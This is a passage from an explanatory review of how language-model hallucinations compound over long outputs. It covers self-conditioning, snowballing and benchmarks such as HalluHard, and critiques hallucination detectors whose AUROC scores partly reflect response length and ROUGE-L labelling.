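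Recovery makes the largest difference. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step and, once wrong, a 20% chance per step of correcting itself. It would be right about 95% of the time at both step 500 and step 5,000. Without recovery, it would have only a 0.7% chance of still being right at step 500. The reasoning models in the graph colouring experiment sometimes recovered by dropping an edge they had invented. But recovery helps more in a reasoning trace, where only the final answer counts, than in a biography, where the reader also sees the mistake.

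The argument assumes that one error does not cause another, and it treats an output as a failure from its first error onwards. Before that point the model has no errors of its own to build on, so propagation can change how many errors follow the first but cannot change the chance of a flawless output.

### Exposure bias and snowballing

Machine-learning researchers worried about error propagation long before chatbots. They call the problem exposure bias because training exposes a model to other people's text and not to its own mistakes. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, cite a 2015 proposal by Ranzato and colleagues to use reinforcement learning so that a model learns to correct its mistakes instead of adding to them.

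In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Zhang, Press and colleagues built three sets of questions that ChatGPT and GPT-4 often answered wrongly, with at least one false claim in the explanation. ChatGPT could identify 67% of its own mistakes, and GPT-4 could identify 87%. They concluded that a model over-commits to an early mistake and then makes further ones that it would otherwise avoid. This might happen, for example, when a model has wrongly said that a number is not prime and can only defend the answer by inventing factors. *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a mechanism in which repeated wrong answers in the context strengthen the model's association with the false outcome.

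The recognition rates suggest that earlier errors cause later ones, but don't establish it. Checking a claim can be easier than producing a correct one, so a model might recognise a false claim that it would have made whatever its first answer was. A stronger test would give the model a right or wrong first answer and compare the explanations that follow.

### Wrong totals in a running sum

Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a task so simple that ignorance could not explain a failure. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number from −99 to 99. At each turn the user sends one word, and the model must add its number to a running total and reply with the new total only. Here is how the scoring would work if the model made one slip:

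| Word | Number | Correct total | Model's total | Scored as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| alarm | 88 | 88 | 88 | correct |
| coach | −31 | 57 | **58** | wrong |
| doubt | −64 | −7 | −6 | correct |
| cable | −32 | −39 | −38 | correct |

The last two totals are wrong, but the model added the right number each time. This measure, called turn accuracy, therefore counts only new mistakes, not those carried over from an earlier wrong total.

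The researchers first ran Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, without any written reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. Earlier errors can't explain this, because each run was perfect until its first mistake. This failure rate implies an average accuracy of about 95% per turn at best. The models were nearly perfect when they only looked up numbers or only added pairs of them, so the difficulty lay in combining these tasks with keeping a running total.

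Turn accuracy also declined as the conversations went on. To find out whether length or earlier mistakes were responsible, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's past replies with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. If all the artificial replies are right, any decline since turn 1 must come from the longer context. Differences in turn-100 accuracy between conversations with different shares of wrong replies can't be due to length, because the conversations are equally long.

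Length and earlier errors each reduced accuracy. Over 100 turns, greater model size largely removed the effect of length but not the effect of earlier errors. The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even when the history contained no errors. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B) stayed nearly perfect with that history, but every model became less accurate as the share of planted errors rose.

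Sinha and colleagues call the effect self-conditioning and suggest that it comes from a model's useful ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. A history full of wrong totals gives the model examples of doing the task wrong. On this account, larger models would still be affected, since they are better at continuing whatever pattern they are given.

### What thinking changed

Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same whatever the share of planted errors, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

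The researchers give two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. Or the setup may have protected them, because it deleted the reasoning from earlier turns and the new traces did not refer back to earlier answers. Planted errors still lowered the accuracy of Gemma 3 models when they wrote out their steps, but their conversations had to keep the earlier steps because the models stopped writing steps without them. The two groups of models therefore differed in both their training and the history they saw. Leaving the old traces in Qwen3's conversations would help separate the effects of training and history.

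Other remedies worked less well. Showing Gemma 3 12B only the most recent turns improved its accuracy, but this shortens the context as well as removing earlier errors, and it is possible only because the latest total contains everything the model needs. Asking the Gemma models to recheck the total at each turn helped at first, but the checks then filled up their context. Rechecking did little for the thinking models, which sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes in the process.

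Thinking also let models add many more numbers in a single reply. The researchers measured the longest list of words that each model could sum correctly at least 80% of the time. The limit was 2,176 words for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. No model that answered directly got past six. All of these models have since been superseded.

Sinha and colleagues use LeCun's assumptions to draw a more hopeful conclusion from this. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the number of steps a model can complete with success rate $s$ is

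$$H_s=\frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

A model that is 99% accurate per step has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9% accuracy the figure is 693, so a gain of less than one percentage point makes the achievable task ten times as long. By the same formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps. The chance of completing a task still falls exponentially with its length, but the decline can be slow enough not to matter for most answers.

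Evidence from realistic agent tasks is much weaker. Sinha and colleagues read the annotations of failed runs on three benchmarks and judged that something like self-conditioning occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). But an agent that repeats a failed search may be imitating its earlier actions, or it may have no better alternative.

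### Wrong references in a conversation

In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) looked for the same effect in conversations closer to ordinary use. Their benchmark has 950 opening questions: 250 each on law, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on coding. Another language model reads the conversation and asks two follow-up questions, so each conversation has three turns. Except in coding, the model under test must cite a source for each factual claim.

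A model judge then searches for the source and reads its full text where it can. It counts a claim as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist as cited or doesn't fully support the claim. In coding tasks, a whole response fails if it installs, imports or calls something that doesn't exist. In a check on about 120 claims, the judge agreed with two human annotators' consensus on 97.0% of verdicts about references and 87.9% of verdicts about content.

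These are the hallucination rates for the two models that Fan and colleagues highlight, neither of them current, averaged over the three turns:

| Model | Law | Research | Medicine | Coding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with thinking | 33.5% | 75.3% | 74.0% | 32.2% | 53.8% |
| the same with web search | 35.6% | 52.6% | 48.8% | 15.8% | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 44.8% | 84.0% | 85.6% | 25.7% | 60.0% |
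| the same with web search | 33.0% | 29.6% | 29.2% | 29.0% | **30.2%** |

A true claim with the wrong source also fails, so a rate of 84% does not mean that 84% of the claims were false. On research questions, search cut the share of Opus's claims with a bad reference from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of claims still had content that the source did not support.

The rates rose from turn to turn in law, research and medicine, and fell in coding. Fan and colleagues say they fell in coding because those conversations narrow from building a program to fixing one function. HalluHard's *Hallucination Benchmark Leaderboard* attributes the rise in the other subjects to models conditioning on their own earlier mistakes.

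The test behind that explanation counted how many incorrect references from the first turn reappeared later in the research conversations. Across the seven models tested, 137 of 1,860 did, or about 7%. The share ranged from 3.7% for DeepSeek's reasoning model to 20.5% for GPT-5.2 without thinking.

Such rare repeats can account for only a small part of the later errors. Opus gave 256 incorrect references in the first turn and repeated 10 of them. If each later turn had about as many incorrect references as the first, repeats would make up about 2% of the later ones for Opus and about 10% for GPT-5.2 without thinking. The test also leaves out unsupported content, which was the more common failure.

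A model that repeats an invented reference may not be copying it from its earlier answer. The follow-up questions stay on the same subject, so the model might invent the same paper again in a fresh conversation, much as image models kept adding the same unseen objects to a photograph. The rise may also occur because follow-ups tend to ask for more specific details. They may also repeat an earlier error, for example by asking about a court case that the first answer invented. Correcting the first answer before asking the second question would show how much of the rise depends on the earlier mistakes.

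### Correcting an error partway through

In *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tried this kind of correction inside reasoning traces. They asked about the technical documents that define internet protocols, which gave them a fixed body of facts to check answers against. The questions included sound ones that the model consistently got wrong and others containing false statements that the model accepted.

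The researchers edited the hallucinated traces at one of three points and had the model continue. The earliest edits changed the later reasoning most. The model accepted 71.83% of the edits, but only 22.5% of cases ended with the hallucination reversed. In one example, the edit led the model to drop a false claim, but the model introduced others and still answered wrongly.

Lu and colleagues interpret this as resistance to correction. It is also evidence against a simple chain of errors, because if the first false claim had caused all the rest, removing it should usually have corrected the answer. When a model lacks several facts about how a protocol works, an edit supplies only one of them. The results on questions containing false statements fit this explanation. In its trace, the model corrected or rejected about 74% of those statements but also produced an average of 5.25 errors of its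 own.

Adding an error can therefore hurt a model's output more than removing one helps it. In the Bridges and Undead puzzles, for example, every move after the illegal one had to fit a board that was already wrong.

### When one statement depends on another

An earlier error can affect a later statement in two ways. The model may use the error as an input, as when a wrong total goes into the next sum. The model may also continue a pattern of mistakes, even when the next statement doesn't depend on the earlier ones. Turn accuracy excludes the first effect, so the planted totals are evidence of the second. The results for DNA sequences are too, because each letter depended only on the input.

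The first effect depends on the task. Suppose a calculation has 100 steps, each with a 1% chance of error and no correction. The final result is right only if every step is, which happens 37% of the time. A biography with 100 unrelated facts and the same error rate also has a 37% chance of being free of errors, but its last fact is still right 99% of the time. LeCun's formula gives the chance that the calculation's final answer is right, but for the biography it gives only the chance that the whole text has no errors. Most documents contain both dependent and unrelated claims. In a company report, a wrong revenue figure makes the growth rate calculated from it wrong but doesn't affect the address of the head office.

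Let $a$ be the chance of an error after a correct statement and $b$ the chance after a wrong one. If only the previous statement matters, the long-run share of wrong statements, $\pi$, satisfies $\pi=(1-\pi)a+\pi b$, so

$$\pi=\frac{a}{1-b+a}.$$

When statements are independent, $b=a$ and the error rate stays at $a$. In a calculation without correction, a wrong total makes the next one wrong, so $b$ is close to 1 and eventually nearly every total is wrong, however small $a$ is.

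Errors in factual prose are much closer to independent. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found that claims from the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, they were 1.71 times as likely. In this larger model, about 29% of claims that followed a supported claim were unsupported, which implies about 50% of those that followed an unsupported one. With these rates, the formula gives a long-run error rate of 37%, so propagation would add only about 8 percentage points even if the whole association were causal.

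This association is probably not all causal. Chakrabarti used only responses that contained both supported and unsupported claims, but some of those responses still cover harder subjects than others, and a single response can have an obscure part where errors are more common. The increase in the ratio with model size is also partly arithmetic. For the smallest model, 74% of claims were unsupported even after a supported one, so a rate of 100% after an unsupported claim would have given a ratio of only 1.35.

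Chakrabarti's broader conclusion, that bigger models are less reliable, has a similar weakness. On one set of prompts, the smallest Qwen3 model's estimated share of unsupported claims rose from 63% at the start of a response to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 14%. The largest model's share rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 153%. The 4-billion-parameter model had the biggest rise in percentage points, about 23. The largest model was still far more accurate at the end of its responses than the smallest was at the start.

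Chakrabarti also changed a model's next-token probabilities at points where they differed sharply from a stronger model's. Doing this only between an unsupported claim and the next claim prevented 21% to 60% of the second errors. But the change relies on the stronger model, which may supply knowledge that the weaker one lacks. Making the same change after supported claims would show whether the benefit depends on an earlier error.

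## Automatic detectors that respond to length

Checking every claim in a long answer is slow, so researchers have looked for faster ways to tell which answers are likely to be wrong. A hallucination detector scores each output, with a higher score meaning that a hallucination is more likely. Some detectors use the probabilities the model assigned to its own words, or its internal states. Others have the model answer the same question several times and measure how much the answers disagree. If a detector's scores partly reflect length, an experiment using it to test whether longer answers contain more hallucinations will tend to find that they do.

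The usual measure of a detector is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen correct one. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, write it as

$$\text{AUROC}=P(g_i<g_j\mid h_i=1,\ h_j=0),$$

where $g$ is the detector's score and $h$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

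Suppose a model answers five questions. Its two hallucinated answers have 14 and 8 words, and its three correct answers have 10, 5 and 1. A detector that only counts words scores the hallucinated answer higher in five of the six possible pairs, failing only when it compares 8 words with 10. So it reaches an AUROC of 5/6, or about 0.83, without checking any facts.

### Labels that favour short answers

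*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) tested six detectors on short factual questions from the NQ-Open, TriviaQA and SQuAD collections, leaving out the passages that accompany SQuAD's questions. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, generated the answers. The researchers labelled each answer in two ways. The first used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in the same order, with a reference answer. Following common practice, they counted an answer as hallucinated if it scored below 0.3. The second used a model judge, GPT-4o mini, to compare the answer's meaning with that of the reference.

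ROUGE-L penalises correct answers for extra words. If the reference is a single word and an answer of $L$ words contains it, the score is

$$\frac{2\cdot\frac{1}{L}\cdot 1}{\frac{1}{L}+1}=\frac{2}{L+1}.$$

When the reference is "1813", the correct answer "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813" scores 0.15 and counts as a hallucination. For the same reference, any other correct answer of six or more words also counts as one. The wrong answer "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against the reference "24 episodes" and passes.

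Labels like these can make length look like an excellent detector. If the references in the five-question example are single words, ROUGE-L relabels the ten-word correct answer as a hallucination. The word counter then ranks every pair correctly, which raises its AUROC from 0.83 to 1.

The same thing happened in the experiment. These are the average AUROCs over the three collections when the prompt contained no sample answers:

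| Detector | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Response length** | **0.790** | 0.643 | **0.908** | 0.644 |
| Semantic entropy (how far ten answers differ in meaning) | 0.751 | **0.760** | 0.782 | **0.712** |
| Eigenscore (how far the internal states behind ten answers differ) | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model found its own words) | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
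| eRank (how varied the internal states are within one answer) | 0.765 | 0.638 | 0.765 | 0.611 |
| Length-normalised entropy | 0.547 | 0.617 | 0.679 | 0.633 |
| LogDet (another measure of internal states) | 0.545 | 0.520 | 0.678 | 0.544 |

With ROUGE-L labels, length beat all six detectors on both models. With the judge's labels, it beat three of the six on Llama and four on Mistral. The paper concludes that simple length measures rival or exceed semantic entropy, but with the judge's labels, semantic entropy had a higher average than those measures on both models, whether or not the prompt included sample answers.

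The paper highlights a 45.9% drop for perplexity on Mistral's NQ-Open answers, where AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.584. The researchers calculated this percentage by dividing the difference by the lower score. Dividing by the original score gives a drop of 31%. Since guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, the detector lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

Three people also checked 200 of Mistral's answers and agreed with the judge far more than with ROUGE-L. The researchers deliberately included answers on which the two methods disagreed, so the sample exaggerates how often ROUGE-L fails on ordinary answers. Even so, ROUGE-L labelled only 7.8% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers correct, while the judge labelled 39.0% correct.

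### Elaboration or artefact?

Length may be a real sign that an answer is wrong. Answers the judge marked wrong tended to be longer than those it marked right. *The Illusion of Progress* suggests that models add context to keep a false answer coherent, or build further mistakes on the first. Length still predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of about 0.64 under the judge's labels, which do not penalise extra words as ROUGE-L does.

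However, the researchers counted refusals as hallucinations, and "I don't have enough information to answer this question" is much longer than "Paris". When the prompt included five sample answers, on both NQ-Open and SQuAD, refusals made up about 27% of the Llama answers counted as wrong. Length may therefore have identified some answers in which the model admitted ignorance instead of elaborating. Repeating the test without refusals would show how well length detects the other wrong answers.

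Alternatively, length may predict the labels and not the errors. Santilli and colleagues show that labelling mistakes unrelated to the detectors' scores do little harm to a comparison, since they only add noise and pull AUROC towards 0.5. If the mistakes and the scores both depend on length, some detectors get an unfair advantage. In tests with four models and four sets of questions, length was competitive when labels were based on shared words or similar embeddings (numerical representations of meaning), but came last when models judged the answers. The model judges' labels also agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Both studies attribute most of length's apparent success on short questions to the labels, but they differ on how much is left.

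*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* used RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people had marked every passage that the source did not support. For Llama 2 13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of responses contained a hallucination, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count alone predicted hallucination with an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the 46 detectors tested on that model's responses. ROUGE-L cannot explain this result, because people supplied the labels. But a response counted as hallucinated if it contained even one unsupported passage, so a constant error rate per token would produce the same rise if the longest responses were about six times as long as the shortest.

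The researchers then compared responses of similar length by calculating AUROC within each fifth. The AUROC of token count fell to between 0.54 and 0.57, as expected when lengths barely differ. On Mistral's responses, two detectors based on word probabilities scored between 0.64 and 0.75 in every fifth, so their scores reflected something besides length. On both Llama models, the same two detectors were near or below chance. *HalluCXR* (2026) found a similar limit with chest X-rays, where length had an AUROC of 0.782 over all questions but 0.449 on targeted questions, which had uniformly short answers.

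Comparing answers of equal length shows whether a detector gives any information beyond word count, but not why longer answers contain more errors. Explaining that increase requires labels that do not depend on length, separate treatment of refusals and, for longer texts, an error rate per claim.

Researchers can also adjust for length statistically. *The First Token Knows* (2026) measured the correlation between a detector's confidence score and answer length after controlling for whether the answer was correct. On one set of questions the correlation almost disappeared, but on TriviaQA it remained at about −0.18 for two of three models. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, fit a straight line to detector scores against length and keep only the remainder:

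$$u'=u-(\alpha L+\beta).$$

Here $u$ is the original score, $L$ is the length of the output, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the line's slope and intercept. Removing the trend works well if length is unrelated to quality, as Vashurin and colleagues found for translation. On school mathematics, longer answers were less accurate, so removing the whole trend would discard useful information. They therefore add back the part of the trend that reflects quality, but they need labelled examples to estimate it.

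### Reasoning traces without their answers

A detector applied to a long reasoning trace may respond mainly to the final answer. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested this by altering traces in two ways. FORCE replaces every final answer with the correct one, in a standard format, and leaves the reasoning unchanged. REMOVE deletes the steps that announce an answer. Both tests still label a trace as wrong if it originally led to a wrong answer, so a detector that assesses reasoning should still be able to identify it.

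They used ten traces per problem from each of five models, on problems in science, mathematics, causal reasoning and tracking objects as they change hands. These are some of the AUROCs:

| Detector | Gemma 3 27B on science, FORCE | REMOVE | Nemotron 30B on mathematics, FORCE | REMOVE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement between answers | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| Semantic negentropy (agreement in meaning) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
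| RACE (agreement between answers and between reasoning paths) | **0.24** | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.61 | 0.61 | **0.76** | 0.77 |
| TRACT (Zollicoffer and colleagues' method) | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.63 |

Exact agreement was bound to fail under FORCE, because it gives every problem the same score once all ten answers are the same. Semantic negentropy also scored exactly 0.50 under FORCE for every model and every set of problems. These results show that both detectors depend on the answer, which is not a defect in methods that only compare answers. RACE's result is more serious, because RACE is supposed to take the reasoning into account. On Gemma's science problems, FORCE made it rate correct traces as more suspicious than incorrect ones. Embedding similarity barely changed in either example, so not every existing detector failed.

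TRACT calculates 11 features from the text of the traces. They include how often a trace asks itself questions, whether words such as "maybe" become more frequent, and whether the ten traces use the same vocabulary halfway through and at the end. It adds up the features in three groups:

$$\text{score}=S+(1-\alpha)(C+V),\qquad \alpha=e^{-(w-28)^2/100}.$$

$S$ covers the structure of the traces, $C$ their local coherence, and $V$ their shared content, while $w$ is the average number of words per step. At 28 words per step, $\alpha$ is 1 and only structure counts. At 10 words, $\alpha$ is about 0.04 and all three groups count almost fully. The score adjusts for step length because a question that signals confusion in a terse trace may be part of a careful explanation in a wordier one.

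TRACT deletes answer announcements before it calculates anything, which largely explains its stable scores. Its accuracy also varied widely, from 0.84 for Nemotron on object-tracking problems to 0.45, worse than guessing, for Amazon Nova Pro on the same type of problem. Five of its 11 features depend on the number of steps or their length, and neither FORCE nor REMOVE holds length constant, so length may still explain part of TRACT's success.

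Agreement between final answers is also useful evidence for someone who only wants to know whether an answer is right. On unaltered traces, combining TRACT with the best of the other detectors raised its average AUROC by 5 to 20 points out of 100, depending on the model.

Reasoning traces can even make detection harder. In *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that detectors using Qwen3-8B's internal states sometimes did worse when the model had written out its reasoning. Traces that lead to the same answer can differ in style, and a detector can learn the style. Their method slightly disturbs the model's internal state at the end of the trace and uses whether the answer changes as a training signal.

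### One false sentence in a long summary

When the source is long, a detector has to find the relevant passage before it can judge a claim. Liu, Halder and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Long Context Hallucination Detection*, built a test from expert-written summaries of book chapters. The chapters averaged 5,101 tokens and the summaries 505. They had GPT-4o alter about half of the summaries by either adding an invented sentence or rewriting a sentence to contradict the original.

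Of the 950 test summaries, 52% contained a planted error, so flagging every summary would be right 52% of the time. GPT-4o mini's flags were right 53.1% of the time, and it missed about a fifth of the faulty summaries. Liu and colleagues trained a smaller detector that reads the chapter and summary in chunks and learns which chunks matter. Its flags were right 54.5% of the time, and it missed about 27% of the faulty summaries. They report that its balanced accuracy, the average of the share of faulty summaries caught and the share of sound ones passed, was 67.2%, but it works out to only about 53% from their other figures.

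The planted errors may also leave clues that a detector could use without the chapter. An extra sentence makes a summary longer, and a sentence by GPT-4o may stand out among human-written ones. Running the trained detector without the chapters would show whether it does use such clues. The dataset shows that the task is hard, but not that length makes it harder, because it doesn't vary chapter length systematically.

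*LongNovel* (2026) does vary the length, using passages from Chinese novels and English books. These are the balanced accuracies, where guessing gives 50%:

| Model | 16,000 tokens | 32,000 | 64,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 78.5% | 81.0% | 83.0% | **83.0%** |
| GPT-5.2 | 78.5% | 77.0% | 81.0% | 74.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75.5% | 66.5% | 68.0% | 67.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.8% | 59.8% | 54.7% | 51.7% |
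| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.5% | 7.7% | 0% | **0%** |

Most models did worse on the longest texts than on the shortest, but DeepSeek-V4-Flash did not. There were only 100 summaries at each of the two longest lengths, and Claude's 95% interval at 100,000 tokens runs from 58% to 76%, which just includes its score at 16,000. Llama scored 0% because it repeated itself or wrote a new summary instead of giving a verdict, and the researchers counted each such response as wrong. The target length of the summaries also rose from 900 to 1,500 words, so the results combine the effects of a longer source and a longer text to check.

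### Comparing detectors across lengths

A fair comparison of detectors must report results separately for each range of lengths, with the number of outputs and the share that contain hallucinations. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) does this for outputs of up to 854 characters. Hallucinations occurred in 44.7% of the shortest quarter of outputs and 69.7% of the longest. The paper's detector had an AUROC above 0.95 in every quarter. In the longest tenth, it scored 0.865 and a model judge scored 0.803, but that tenth contained only 31 outputs, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

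The share of outputs that are hallucinations affects how often a detector's warnings are right. Suppose a detector catches 80% of hallucinations and wrongly flags 20% of sound outputs at every length. With the shares above, its warnings would be right 76% of the time for the shortest outputs and 90% for the longest, even though the detector is no better at judging long outputs.

AUROC within each length range does not show whether a detector gives longer outputs higher scores overall. A detector might rank outputs of similar length perfectly but give all long outputs high scores, so a single cut-off would flag nearly every long one. Reports should therefore include the share of sound outputs flagged in each range at a fixed cut-off. They should also give the AUROC of length alone under the same labels, since a detector is only worth using if it performs better than a word count.

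Studies also need to describe their labels, including whether one error is enough to mark a whole text as hallucinated and whether refusals or missing verdicts count as errors. Lengths given in tokens can mislead because the count depends on the tokenizer. The longest texts in *LongNovel* average 100,000 tokens with Qwen3's tokenizer and 140,000 with GPT-4o's.
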